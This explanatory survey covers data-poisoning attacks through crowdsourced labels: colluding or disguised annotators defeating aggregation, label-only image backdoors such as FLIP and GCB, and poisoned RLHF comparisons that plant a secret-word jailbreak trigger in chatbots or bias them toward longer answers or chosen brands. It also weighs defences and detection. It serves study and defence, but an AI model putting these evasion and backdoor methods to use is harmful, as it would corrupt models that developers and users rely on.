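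| Workers per item | Wrong result: no colluders, workers 80% accurate | Wrong result: 10% collude, others always right | Wrong result: 10% collude, others 80% accurate | Chance that someone leaks the item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% | 28.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 2.8% | 19.1% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 0.9% | 13.8% | 4.9% |

Using five workers instead of one therefore halves the error rate in the most realistic of these cases but makes a leak nearly five times as likely.

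These results depend on random assignment. On an open marketplace, workers choose their own tasks, so a group may be able to concentrate its votes. Suppose there are 1,000 items with three votes each, and the group casts 10 per cent of the votes, or 300. If it can put two votes on each item it wants to change, it changes 150 items, or 15 per cent, instead of the 2.8 per cent expected under random assignment. With five votes per item, the group casts 500 votes and needs three for each item, so it can change 166 items, and the extra redundancy gives no protection.

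Random assignment also prevents the group from choosing which items end up with wrong labels. If it wants to mislabel 1,000 particular photographs, and each gets three votes and all other workers answer correctly, it will succeed on about 28. This matters for an attack such as FLIP, which plants a backdoor in a classifier by changing the labels of chosen images.

*Mitigating Observation Biases in Crowdsourced Label Aggregation* (2023) describes a test that added simulated workers to real datasets until they supplied half of all labels. In one version they answered at random, and in the other they all gave the same randomly chosen label. An ordinary majority vote became less accurate as the number of random workers grew, while a weighted vote that corrects for how often workers answer stayed accurate. Its advantage was even greater when the simulated workers all gave the same label. However,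 the simulated workers answered every item, which probably made them easier to discount than a group that answered as few items as everyone else.

Collusion can undermine gold questions too. Checco, Bates and Demartini, in *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, found that workers who pool information can recognise which questions are likely to be gold, even when the requester randomises them. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the likely gold questions without neglecting the others, so the overall quality of their work rose. But a group that wanted to corrupt the labels could use the same knowledge to answer the likely gold questions correctly and give false answers to the rest.

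A requester can look for collusion by checking whether workers make the same mistakes. On a ten-class task, two honest workers who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and whose errors fall evenly across the wrong classes, should give the same wrong answer on about 0.4 per cent of the items they share. A rate of 10 per cent would suggest that their errors are not independent. On a two-class task, the expected rate for honest workers is already 4 per cent, so the requester needs many more shared items to tell collusion from chance. The requester also needs some way to know which answers are wrong. Even then, the check would flag honest workers who misunderstood the same instruction, as well as workers who used the same chatbot.

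### Attackers who earn high weights first

Always giving the wrong answer is a poor strategy against Dawid and Skene's model, because the model soon gives such a worker low reliability scores. *Attack under Disguise* (Miao, Li and colleagues, 2018) studied simulated attackers who take these scores into account. They agree with the honest workers on items where a false label would not change the result. This raises their scores, so their false labels count for more on items where the vote is close.

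The attack software searches for the set of labels that changes as many results as possible while keeping the attackers' scores high. It repeatedly runs the aggregation, checks how the results change, and adjusts the false labels. Miao and colleagues tested it on three real datasets in which each question had two possible answers. Depending on the dataset, workers judged either whether a smile in a photograph showed real enjoyment, whether two descriptions referred to the same product, or whether a tweet about a company was positive.

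| Dataset | Items | Honest workers | Labels per item | Results changed when 27% of workers were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiles | 2,134 | 64 | About 8 | Nearly 50% |
| Product pairs | 8,315 | 176 | 3 | At most 30% |
| Tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20 | About 2% |

Attackers who answered at random or always opposed the expected result had little effect on the smile dataset, even at 27 per cent. Two disguised attackers changed more than 10 per cent of its results, at least 213, by giving 250 labels each, fewer than an average honest worker gave. The dataset had nearly 18,000 honest labels.

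When 5 per cent of the workers were malicious, the model gave the disguised attackers higher reliability scores than the honest workers. A requester who removed the lowest-scoring workers would therefore have removed honest people and kept the attackers.

Twenty labels per item seem to have protected the tweets well, but the number of labels cannot be the whole explanation. The product pairs had only three labels each and still changed less than the smiles, which had about eight. Judging whether a smile is genuine is difficult, so the honest workers probably disagreed more often, which let a few votes reverse more of the results.

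The measure counts every changed result, including any that corrected a wrong label. More importantly, Miao and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the aggregation method and every honest worker's answers. They call this reasonable because an attacker might intercept the answers on their way to the requester, but workers on a marketplace do not normally see one another's labels. With 3 per cent malicious workers, the attack still did better than the simpler strategies when the attacker knew the honest labels for only 30 per cent of the items, though it changed fewer results than with full knowledge. Tahmasebian's *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning* also treats an attacker who knows the method and the other answers as the worst case.

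### Shifting numerical ratings

The same idea works against CRH. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) used a real dataset in which 38 workers rated the strength of emotion in 700 texts from −100 to 100, with ten ratings per text. The study added simulated malicious workers who tried to shift the combined ratings of 60 texts. To avoid looking suspicious, they kept every false rating between the lowest and highest honest ratings of the same text.

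With 10 per cent malicious workers, the average error under CRH was 93.69. Fang and colleagues measured error as squared distance, so a typical targeted rating moved by about 10 points (the square root of 93.69 is 9.7) on a 200-point scale. They measured each distance from the combined rating before the attack, which may itself have been wrong, and averaged the squares over the 60 targeted texts alone.

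A shift of 10 points is still large for such a small group. Under the researchers' formula, 10 per cent meant four malicious workers, and only one of them rated each targeted text, alongside ten honest workers. If all eleven ratings had equal weight, the false one would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to shift the result by 9.7 points. The malicious workers could probably achieve this with less extreme ratings because CRH gave them extra weight. In a separate test with 20 per cent malicious workers, those workers had higher weights than the honest ones.

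The malicious workers earned these weights because the software made them rate like the majority wherever a false rating would have moved the result very little. Simpler attacks, such as random ratings or always giving the highest honest rating, did less damage. As with Miao and colleagues' attack, the strongest version assumed the attacker knew all the honest ratings, and the attack weakened as the attacker saw fewer of them.

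Fang and colleagues tested two defences. The first, Median-of-Weighted-Average, sorts the workers who rated an item by their ratings, divides them into a few groups, and takes the median of the groups' weighted averages. A false rating at the top of the range falls into the highest group, whose average has little influence on the median.

The second defence, Maximize Influence of Estimation, calculates how much the combined ratings would change without each worker, removes the workers who make the largest difference, and runs CRH on the rest. This has to be done with care, since an unusually accurate worker can also make a large difference.

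Both defences reduced the error in tests on the emotion ratings, temperature forecasts and artificial data. Removing influential workers worked better, but the comparison favoured it because it assumed that the requester knew an attack was under way and how many workers were malicious. A real requester would rarely know either. The median method does not require this knowledge, but it also weakens as the number of attackers grows. On the temperature forecasts, with 30 per cent malicious workers, its average squared error was still 14.57, equivalent to about 3.8 degrees.

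A simpler defence for a requester who expects at most *k* dishonest raters is to drop the *k* highest and *k* lowest ratings and average the rest. In *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, Guo and Kong (2025) proved that this is the best possible rule under certain conditions, even if the dishonest raters collude and know the right answer. The additional loss depends on the dishonest raters' share of the group, not on their number. The proof assumes that honest raters are equally accurate and give yes-or-no reports, that the share of dishonest raters stays below a limit, and that loss is measured in one particular way. When Guo and Kong allowed a wider range of reports and of relations between the raters' information, they found that a small dishonest group could do serious harm.

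### Recovering good items from a reliable minority

All of these methods have difficulty when dishonest workers outnumber honest ones. Traganitis and Giannakis (2021), in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, propose using software to separate the two groups based on how often each pair of workers agrees. If honest workers' errors are independent, as Dawid and Skene's model assumes, their rates of agreement follow a mathematical pattern that colluders are likely to break.

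The pattern alone does not show which group is honest, so the requester must either assume that most workers are honest or know at least one it can trust. The method also needs more than *K*² honest workers for a task with *K* classes, or more than 100 for ten classes. It assumes that attackers do not see the honest workers' answers, whereas the strongest attacks by Miao and Fang and their colleagues assume that attackers do see them.

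Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a requester can find good items even if most workers are dishonest and nobody knows in advance whom to trust. In their basic setting, *n* workers rate *n* items for quality between 0 and 1. A share α of the workers is reliable, and the rest may behave in any way, including colluding with full knowledge of how the reliable workers behave. Each worker rates up to *k* randomly chosen items, and the requester rates *k₀* items itself. The requester wants to find the best share β of the items, such as the best tenth.

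The theorem states that if

*k* ≥ Ω(1 / (βα³ε⁴)) and *k₀* ≥ Ω(log(1 / (αβε)) / (βε²))

then, with a probability of at least 99 per cent, the requester can select β*n* items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best β*n*. The symbol Ω means "at least some fixed constant times". Neither requirement contains *n*, so a requester with a million workers and items would not have to rate more of them than one with 100,000.

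The method depends on reliable workers agreeing with one another. They form a group containing a share α of all workers, and there can be at most 1/α separate groups of that size. If 20 per cent of workers are reliable, there are at most five candidate groups, and the requester can find the reliable one by comparing each group's ratings with the requester's own.

Finding the groups is the hard part, because two workers who each rate a few items out of thousands have probably rated none in common. The software treats the ratings as a large table with most of its entries missing. For each worker, it predicts a list of the items they would rate among the best, favouring solutions in which many workers have the same list. All lists have the same maximum length, because otherwise a spammer who gave top ratings to half of the items would have more influence than an honest worker who gave them to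 a tenth. Finally, the software compares the lists with the requester's ratings and combines those that match best.

The requester needs to rate some items itself because dishonest workers can produce ratings that look as consistent as honest ones. Suppose that 40 of 100 workers are reliable. Another 40 could secretly shuffle the list of items and rate each item as a reliable worker would rate the one that took its place. Their ratings would agree with one another as well as the honest ratings do, with the same mix of high and low scores. No calculation based on the workers' ratings alone could tell the two groups apart. But if the requester rates a few items itself, its ratings will match the honest group's much better. When honest workers are in the majority, the dishonest ones are too few to form a second group of the same size.

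The theorem shows how the amount of work grows, but it is not a practical guide. If 40 per cent of workers are reliable, the requester wants the best half of the items, and ε is 0.1, the first formula gives 312,500 ratings per worker before multiplying by the unknown constant. The second gives about 780 ratings by the requester. Steinhardt and colleagues say the workers' requirement is probably higher than necessary, but the requester's is close to the minimum.

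Some of the assumptions are modest. Reliable workers only have to rank the items in roughly the same order as the requester, not give the same scores. If the requester gives yes-or-no ratings, a worker who matches them 60 per cent of the time still counts as reliable, although the guaranteed loss in quality is then up to six times as large.

Other assumptions are harder to meet on a real platform. The requester must assign items at random, but marketplace workers usually choose their own. Reliable workers must make independent errors, and their errors are not independent if they consult the same chatbot or misunderstand the instructions in the same way. The software also needs a value for α, the share of reliable workers. A person who can open Sybil accounts cheaply can lower that share without the requester knowing. Each time α halves, the theorem requires eight times as many ratings from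 each worker.

The guarantee also concerns the average quality of the selected items. With ε at 0.1, a selection of 10,000 items could include 1,000 worthless ones and still meet the guarantee if the rest were perfect. An attacker targeting only one kind of item, such as photographs of wheelchair users, might need fewer.

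## Planting a backdoor in a classifier by changing labels only

The kind of damage an attacker does depends on which labels they change. An attacker who wants to lower a model's overall accuracy can change almost any labels, though the survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) notes that choosing them strategically has a stronger effect than choosing them at random. Requesters usually measure overall accuracy, so they have a good chance of noticing the drop.

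An attacker may instead want the model to misclassify certain ordinary inputs, such as photographs of wheelchair users. A requester who tests the model on those inputs will find the errors, even if overall accuracy does not reveal them.

A backdoor is harder to find because the model behaves normally unless the input contains a trigger, which is a signal the attacker has chosen. For example, a backdoored classifier might recognise lorries correctly but label them "deer" whenever a faint striped pattern covers the picture. Researchers measure such an attack by clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test images that the model classifies correctly, and by attack success rate, the share of images with the trigger that the model puts in the attacker's chosen class. The attacker wants both to be high, but a requester who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy.

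### Why backdoors seemed to need altered images

In the standard attack, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and labels them all "deer". The network learns that the patch means "deer". *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) divides backdoor attacks into two main families. In dirty-label attacks, the altered images carry wrong labels. In clean-label attacks, the images keep their correct labels, and the attacker alters them so that the network still learns to respond to the trigger.

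Both families require control over the images, which an annotator lacks. The requester supplies the images, keeps its own copies and gets back only labels. Rong, Shen and colleagues write in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) that companies widely regarded outsourced labelling as secure for this reason, and because a few wrong labels have little effect on a model's accuracy.

In *Clean-image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) showed that changing labels alone could plant a backdoor in models that give each image several labels. The trigger is a combination of objects, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light, and the attacker changes the labels of training photographs that contain it. The method does not suit tasks with one label per image, and it works only on photographs that happen to show all the objects.

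Rong and colleagues extended the idea to ordinary classification, using features that some training images already have. If every photograph taken on a cloudy day had the label "deer", a network might learn to associate clouds with deer. Their experiments used a feature that people would not notice, a weighted sum of the pixel values in a tiny square at the corner of the image. They changed the labels of the 5 per cent of CIFAR-10 images that scored highest on it. The trained network then put 89.9 per cent of the test images that already had the feature into the attacker's class. The attack succeeded on 48.2 per cent of other test images that they altered slightly to add the feature.

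### How FLIP chooses which labels to change

*Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) had already reported much higher success rates with a method called FLIP (Flipping Labels to Inject Poison). FLIP lets the attacker choose the trigger in advance, even though none of the requester's training images contain it.

A large set of numbers called weights determines how a neural network behaves. During training, software compares the network's answers on a small batch of images with the labels, then adjusts the weights slightly to bring the answers closer to the labels. Changing a label therefore changes the adjustment, and two different batches can move the weights in nearly the same direction. FLIP searches for labels that make clean images move the weights as images with the trigger would.

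The attacker first trains their own network on altered images to give it the backdoor, saving copies of its weights along the way. The requester never receives this network. Starting from a saved copy, the software compares how the weights would change after training on a batch that includes images with the trigger and after training on the clean versions of the same images. It changes the labels on the clean versions to bring the two weight changes closer together, and repeats this with many batches and saved copies.

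At this stage a label can be a mixture, such as part lorry and part deer, but a classification task accepts only one class per image. FLIP therefore ranks the images by how strongly the mixture favours a wrong class over the right one. It changes the labels at the top of the ranking and leaves the rest correct. When the requester trains a network on these labels, its weights follow roughly the same path as those of the attacker's network, and it acquires a similar backdoor.

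Jha and colleagues tested this mainly on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They tried to make the network classify lorries as deer when a faint striped pattern covered the picture. The table compares FLIP with relabelling random lorries as deer.

| Labels changed | Share of all labels | Clean accuracy with FLIP | Attack success with FLIP | Attack success with random lorries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
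| 0 | 0% | 92.4% | 0.1% | – |
| 150 | 0.3% | 92.3% | 12.4% | – |
| 300 | 0.6% | 92.1% | 54.9% | – |
| 500 | 1% | 91.7% | 87.2% | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2% | 90.7% | 99.4% | 16.2% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 89.9% | 99.8% | 23.0% |

With 1,000 changed labels, the attack succeeded 99.4 per cent of the time. Jha and colleagues report that clean accuracy fell by 1.8 percentage points, although their detailed results imply 1.7. Choosing the lorries whose pixels most resembled the striped pattern gave a success rate of 17.9 per cent for 1,000 labels, hardly better than choosing at random.

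Random relabelling reached 94.9 per cent only when it changed 5,000 labels, one for every lorry in the training set. Clean accuracy then fell to 83 per cent, a drop close to the share of test images that show lorries, which is one in ten. The network had probably just learned to classify all lorries as deer, with or without the trigger.

When Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) reran FLIP in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, accuracy fell by 1.7 points on average but by 13.3 points for the class under attack. With ten classes of equal size, that class accounts for more than three-quarters of the total loss. A requester who checks accuracy class by class therefore has a better chance of noticing that something is wrong.

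The success rate also depends on the trigger and the network. Changing 300 labels gave 95.3 per cent success when the trigger was small black-and-white patches in the four corners, but changing 1,500 gave only 29.9 per cent when it was three coloured pixels. With the striped pattern and 1,000 changed labels, success was 81.2 per cent on ResNet-18, a larger network than the ResNet-32 in the main test, and 48.0 per cent on VGG-19, which has a different design.

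To use the backdoor, the attacker must also get the trigger into the model's input. Someone who uploads a picture to a website can add faint stripes to it first. It would be much harder to make the stripes appear in a car camera's picture of a lorry.

### When the attacker knows less

In the main test, the attacker knew all the training images and what kind of network the requester would use. Jha and colleagues then gave the attacker only part of the dataset but still allowed 1,000 label changes.

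| Share of training images the attacker knows | Attack success |
|---|---|
| 100% | 99.4% |
| 80% | 96.6% |
| 60% | 85.5% |
| 40% | 62.5% |
| 20% | 15.7% |

Not knowing the requester's network mattered less in their tests. Labels designed for ResNet-32 worked 86.9 per cent of the time on ResNet-18, slightly better than labels designed for ResNet-18 itself. They also did about as well on VGG-19 as labels designed for that network. The attack worked least well on a vision transformer, a very different design that had already been trained on another large image collection. The requester trained only its final layer on the corrupted labels, and the attack succeeded 31.1 per cent of the time with 1,000 changed labels and 40.2 per cent with 1,500.

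Xu and colleagues got much worse results when the attacker's network differed from the requester's. With 3 per cent of the labels changed, FLIP succeeded only 3.4 per cent of the time on a vision transformer, and they conclude that it is impractical for an attacker who cannot predict which network the requester will use. Their version had the harder task of working on images of every class rather than only lorries, so the two sets of results do not directly contradict each other.

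Xu and colleagues also developed a newer label-only attack, Generative Clean-Image Backdoors (GCB). It looks for a trigger among variations already in the images, usually differences in colour, instead of starting with one the attacker has picked. When the attacker had access to only 10 per cent of CIFAR-10, GCB succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time and FLIP 20.4 per cent. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the figures were 68.2 and 1.3 per cent.

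GCB also requires changing very few labels. When the attacker had access to all of CIFAR-10, changing about 45 labels, or 0.1 per cent of those outside the attacker's chosen class, gave a success rate of 98.5 per cent. However, the attacker has to run each input through software that adds the trigger, and in the experiments that software also received the image's true class.

### Labels supplied by another model

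Some requesters use knowledge distillation, in which an existing model (the teacher) labels the data used to train a new one (the student). The student is trained only on clean images, so researchers thought it would not inherit a backdoor from the teacher. Jha and colleagues confirmed this for an ordinary backdoor. The trigger worked on their teacher 99.9 per cent of the time but on the student only 0.2 per cent, because the teacher had labelled the clean images normally.

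They then designed softFLIP, a variant of FLIP in which the attacker alters the teacher's labels. A teacher's label can split probability among several classes, so softFLIP can keep mixtures that FLIP must reduce to single classes. At full strength on a ResNet-18 student, it succeeded 98.7 per cent of the time, with clean accuracy of 93.0 per cent. Even when the correct labels made up 80 per cent of the mixture, it succeeded 86.1 per cent of the time. Reducing each of those mixed labels to its most likely class lowered the success rate to 57.3 per cent.

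softFLIP adjusts labels across the whole dataset, which a crowd worker could not do but a company that supplies the teacher model could. The requester would have nothing to compare the company's labels with unless it also got labels from elsewhere.

### Finding the changed labels

Jha and colleagues tested three defences that filter out suspicious images before the final training. Each first trains a network on the suspect labels and examines its features, the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent images. Two of the defences failed to stop most of the attacks that used stripes or corner patches. The third, SPECTRE, deletes statistically unusual groups of images within each class. With 1,500 changed labels, it cut the success rate of the striped trigger from 99.8 to 1.7 per cent, and Jha and colleagues recommend it to practitioners.

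Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, point out that this approach uses features from a network trained on the false labels. That network has learned to represent the mislabelled lorries as deer, so its features help to hide the changes. Dey and Islam tested whether features from a network that had never seen the labels would work better.

One of Dey and Islam's tests was a simple neighbour check. For each image, it finds the 20 images with the most similar features and counts how many have a different label. A dog labelled "cat" should stand out if most of its neighbours are labelled "dog". They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false label looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

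For an attack that made the network classify dogs as cats, the neighbour check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network. It scored 0.967 with features from DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with features from a network of the same design as the poisoned one but trained on correct labels. The poisoned network's features were therefore poor because of the false labels rather than its design. A requester could not use the third option, because it requires the correct labels, and having those would make the check unnecessary.

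Their best method on most measures compares each image with the average features of every class:

suspicion = similarity to the best-matching class − similarity to the class on its label

To make the averages more reliable, the software recalculates each one without the 20 per cent of images in the class that fit it worst. It then deletes the most suspicious images, and the requester trains a new network on the rest. The table compares this audit with SPECTRE on data in which FLIP had changed 1,500 labels.

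| Attack | Defence | Images deleted | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry to deer | None | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Lorry to deer | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Lorry to deer | DINOv2 audit | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat | None | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat | SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat | DINOv2 audit | 2,728 (5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

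SPECTRE stopped the attack on lorries, but to catch 90 per cent of the false labels, it had to delete 8,555 correctly labelled images, compared with 69 for the DINOv2 audit. Dey and Islam estimate that the audit adds about 8 per cent to the time needed to train a network once, while SPECTRE requires a complete extra training run.

After the audit, the attack still succeeded about 24 per cent of the time on each of three harder pairs of classes: dog to cat, cat to dog and car to lorry. Some of this is ordinary confusion, since a network trained on correct labels also classified 6.1 per cent of dogs with the trigger as cats. The rest probably survives because even DINOv2 gives some dogs features similar to those of cats, so a false label on them does not stand out. Dey and Islam counted 265 dogs that an attacker could relabel as "cat" without most of their neighbours having a different label.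 They found no lorries that could be relabelled as "deer" in this way.

A good detection score also did not guarantee a safe model. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the audit, at 0.959 against 0.951. But when each method was used to delete the same number of images, the attack's success rate was 67.3 per cent after Confident Learning and 25.7 per cent after the audit. AUROC depends on the order of all 50,000 images, while the requester deletes only the few thousand that look most suspicious.

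An attacker who knows about the audit can choose false labels that it is likely to miss. In one such simulated attack on dogs, the audit found only 1.4 per cent of the false labels, while the neighbour check found 58.5 per cent. But hiding also weakened the attack. In related tests where the attacker avoided one of the two checks, the success rate after deletion was 14 to 24 per cent, and deletion accounted for only 4 or 5 percentage points of the reduction. Dey and Islam warn that a better attacker might do more damage, because theirs did not redesign the whole attack to avoid detection.

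Dey and Islam's results for the striped trigger closely matched those of Jha and colleagues. Their success rate for the corner patches was 32.4 per cent, while Jha and colleagues had reported 99.9 per cent. Dey and Islam put a patch in one corner of the image rather than all four, so their result is weak evidence about whether the original was correct.

Their tests all used CIFAR-10 and one type of network. DINOv2's training images came from the web and resemble CIFAR-10's, so it might be much less useful for medical scans or satellite pictures. They also tested only one attack, FLIP. In Xu and colleagues' main comparison of nine recent defences, which did not include SPECTRE, GCB still succeeded 87 per cent of the time on average. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels, including DivideMix, did not stop it either, probably because GCB's false labels form a consistent pattern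 that a network can learn. The DINOv2 audit might still catch those labels, because a mislabelled image still looks like its true class, but neither paper tests this.

### From the laboratory to a crowd

In all of these experiments, the researchers changed labels in a finished dataset and trained a network on the result, without using crowd workers, a labelling platform or a vote. Dey and Islam state that they did not attack any deployed system, and there seems to be no published study in which anyone tried a label-only backdoor through a real crowd.

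This matters because FLIP sets the final label of every image it selects, whereas a crowd worker labels only the images the platform assigns and may be outvoted by other workers. As calculated earlier, a group making up 10 per cent of workers can change the labels of only 2.8 per cent of the images it targets if each image gets three votes. The table extends this calculation to larger groups and to the 1,000 labels in FLIP's main test, assuming that the platform assigns images at random and everyone else answers correctly.

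| Share of workers who collude | Changed with one label per image | Changed with three votes | Changed with five votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 28 | 9 |
| 20% | 200 | 104 | 58 |
| 30% | 300 | 216 | 163 |
| 50% | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Jha and colleagues did not test as few as 28 changed labels, but even 150 gave a success rate of only 12.4 per cent. With three votes per image, a group making up 10 per cent of workers could try to compensate by voting "deer" on every lorry it saw. This would change the labels of about 140 of the 5,000 lorries, but the group could not choose which ones, and changing labels at random is a much weaker attack. To control 300 of the original 1,000 labels, the group would need to make up about 36 per cent of all workers.

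Timing is another obstacle. FLIP has to analyse the images before it can select any labels, but a worker first sees an image when the task opens and must answer within a time limit. The attacker could prepare in advance if the images were already public, but a company's own photographs usually are not. If each image went to three people, 10 per cent of workers could pool what they saw and would eventually view about 27 per cent of the images. FLIP's success rate was 15.7 per cent with 20 per cent of the images and 62.5 per cent with 40 per cent, but those tests let the attacker set the final labels.

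These obstacles are smaller if the requester buys only one label per image. A worker or group that labelled a tenth of the dataset would then see those images and decide their labels, which is close to the situation in which GCB succeeded 90.3 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues say that this extends the threat to individual annotators. With three votes per image, a group would need about 20 per cent of the workers to decide a tenth of the labels. It would still have to study the images before answering.

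Letting workers choose their own images would help the attacker even more. Labelling CIFAR-10 with three votes per image takes 150,000 votes. A group that could pick its images would need only 2,000 of those votes, or 1.3 per cent, to cast two on each of FLIP's 1,000 images. *Blackbox Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* found, in tests on existing datasets, that choosing which items to label made attacks on unknown voting rules more successful, though those attacks aimed to produce wrong labels rather than a backdoor. Colluders on Mechanical Turk might have been able to skip the images they did not want, but finding 1,000 particular images among 50,000 this way would have been slow.

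Recruiting the group might be easier than coordinating it. Lasecki and colleagues found many crowd workers willing to pass on sensitive information for a small payment, although joining a campaign of false labelling would demand much more of them. Quality checks would probably not expose the colluders, because if the platform assigned images at random, each colluder would need to mislabel only about 2 per cent of their images. Ordinary Mechanical Turk workers who labelled CIFAR-10 for Wei, Zhu and colleagues were wrong about 18 per cent of the time.

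In the FLIP experiments, all the labels that the attacker left alone were correct, which would rarely be true of a crowd's work. Other workers' errors might keep the classifier from learning the planted pattern, or they might make the false labels harder to find.

FLIP's assumptions fit some other attackers much better. A dishonest labelling company that returns a finished dataset has all the images in advance and decides every label, as does anyone who can edit the file of combined labels before the requester downloads it. Jha and colleagues say the computing for a basic version of the attack takes under one hour on a single graphics processor.

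## Poisoning a chatbot through preference ratings

FLIP works only if the attacker can set the final labels of chosen images, which a crowd worker usually cannot do. Chatbot training can give an annotator more control. In the process researchers have studied most, one worker writes the prompt, reads two answers to it and decides which is better. Nobody else rates that comparison, so no second vote can correct a bad rating.

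### Where an annotator can influence RLHF

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) divides RLHF into four stages. The developer first trains a language model to imitate example conversations (supervised fine-tuning). Annotators then compare pairs of the model's answers, and the developer trains a reward model on their choices. Finally, an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model gives its answers higher scores.

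Annotators have the most direct influence in the second stage, because their choices are the reward model's training data. They can also affect the first stage if they write example answers or if the developer reuses the answers they preferred. In the last stage the reward model does all the rating, but the developer may reuse the annotators' prompts.

A reward model gives each answer a number, *r*. Most developers assume that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between the two numbers:

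P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

If responses A and B have equal scores, the chance that a rater chooses A is 50 per cent. If A scores two points more, it is 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, so a false choice moves both scores in the wrong direction.

Most of the experiments use a public collection of comparisons that Anthropic released in 2022. In its "harmless" part, which has about 42,500 comparisons, workers tried to provoke harmful answers and then marked the less harmful of two. A developer cannot find an attacker in such data by looking for harmful prompts, because the honest workers wrote them too.

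### What happened to the reward model

Rando and Tramèr simulated dishonest annotators who added a secret word to their prompts and rated the more harmful answer as better. The goal was a chatbot that refuses harmful requests as usual but complies when the user includes the word. This backdoor, with the secret word as its trigger, works on any harmful request, including topics the attacker never wrote about.

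The table shows the accuracy of reward models with 7 and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) on prompts with the trigger. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share of comparisons poisoned | Accuracy, 7 billion | Accuracy, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 45.1% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 42.0% |
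| 3% | 38.2% | 29.5% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 28.4% |

Averaged over the two sizes, poisoning 0.5 per cent of the data, or about 212 comparisons, cut the reward model's accuracy with the trigger present from 75 to 44 per cent. One busy worker could plausibly supply that many comparisons. Accuracy below 50 per cent means the model scores the harmful answer higher more than half the time. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed between 73 and 77 per cent at every level of poisoning, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

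### Why the final chatbot was harder to poison

The backdoor survived into the final chatbot only when the attacker poisoned about 5 per cent of the comparisons, ten times the earlier share. This was true of chatbots with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr say that poisoning so many comparisons may be impractical, and they describe RLHF as surprisingly robust.

One reason is that the attacker cannot write the chatbot's answers in the last stage. The chatbot has to produce a harmful answer by itself before the reward model can reward it. Suppose it initially does so for 2 per cent of prompts with the trigger and answers each prompt once. Training would then include only about 4 harmful answers to reinforce if 0.5 per cent of the data were poisoned, and about 43 if 5 per cent were. More poisoning also makes the reward model more confident in its wrong scores, so each of those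 answers gets a larger reward.

The training algorithm also penalizes the chatbot for moving far from its starting point, which probably makes a rare new behaviour harder to learn. Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation, which is that RLHF has to tolerate frequent disagreement among honest annotators and may therefore tolerate some poisoning too.

All of this assumes that the developer reuses the workers' prompts in the last stage, as Anthropic's published method did. If the developer used new prompts from elsewhere, the reward model would still be poisoned, but the chatbot would probably never see the trigger during this training and so would not learn how to respond to it.

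Some attacks succeeded with less than 5 per cent. An attack on a single topic, murder, succeeded with 3 per cent, though it had limited effect on other topics. A 3 per cent attack also succeeded when the last stage went through the data twice, but its effect was weaker than that of a 5 per cent attack after one pass.

### Longer answers and promoted brands

Annotators on most platforms can choose between answers but cannot add a secret word to the prompt. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested what an attacker could do by changing choices alone. It used a method called RankPoison to try to make a 7-billion-parameter chatbot write longer answers, which cost more because companies often charge by length.

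Wang and colleagues reversed 5 per cent of the choices in a public dataset. The poisoned chatbot then gave a longer answer than a clean one to 73 per cent of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 to 86 tokens (words or parts of words). The share of harmful answers rose only from 7.4 to 9.9 per cent. When they instead picked the comparisons to reverse more or less at random from those that favoured a shorter answer, 57 per cent of the chatbot's answers were longer than the clean one's and 13.7 per cent were harmful.

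RankPoison depends on searching the whole dataset for suitable pairs and using a reward model trained on the honest choices to avoid those that would damage safety most. A single rater sees only their own tasks and has no such reward model.

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) tested a more powerful attacker, who could write whole comparisons and add them to a dataset. The planted answers praised or criticised a chosen company or group, such as Coca-Cola or refugees, and the attack needed no trigger. When these comparisons made up 1 to 5 per cent of the data, the reward model scored the planted answers above the ones people had originally preferred in 80 to 95 per cent of cases on one of the two datasets. In most tests, a single round of further training at least doubled how often the chatbot expressed the opinion the attacker wanted.

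This attacker is more like someone who uploads a corrupted dataset than like a crowd worker, though an annotator who writes example answers would have some of the same power.

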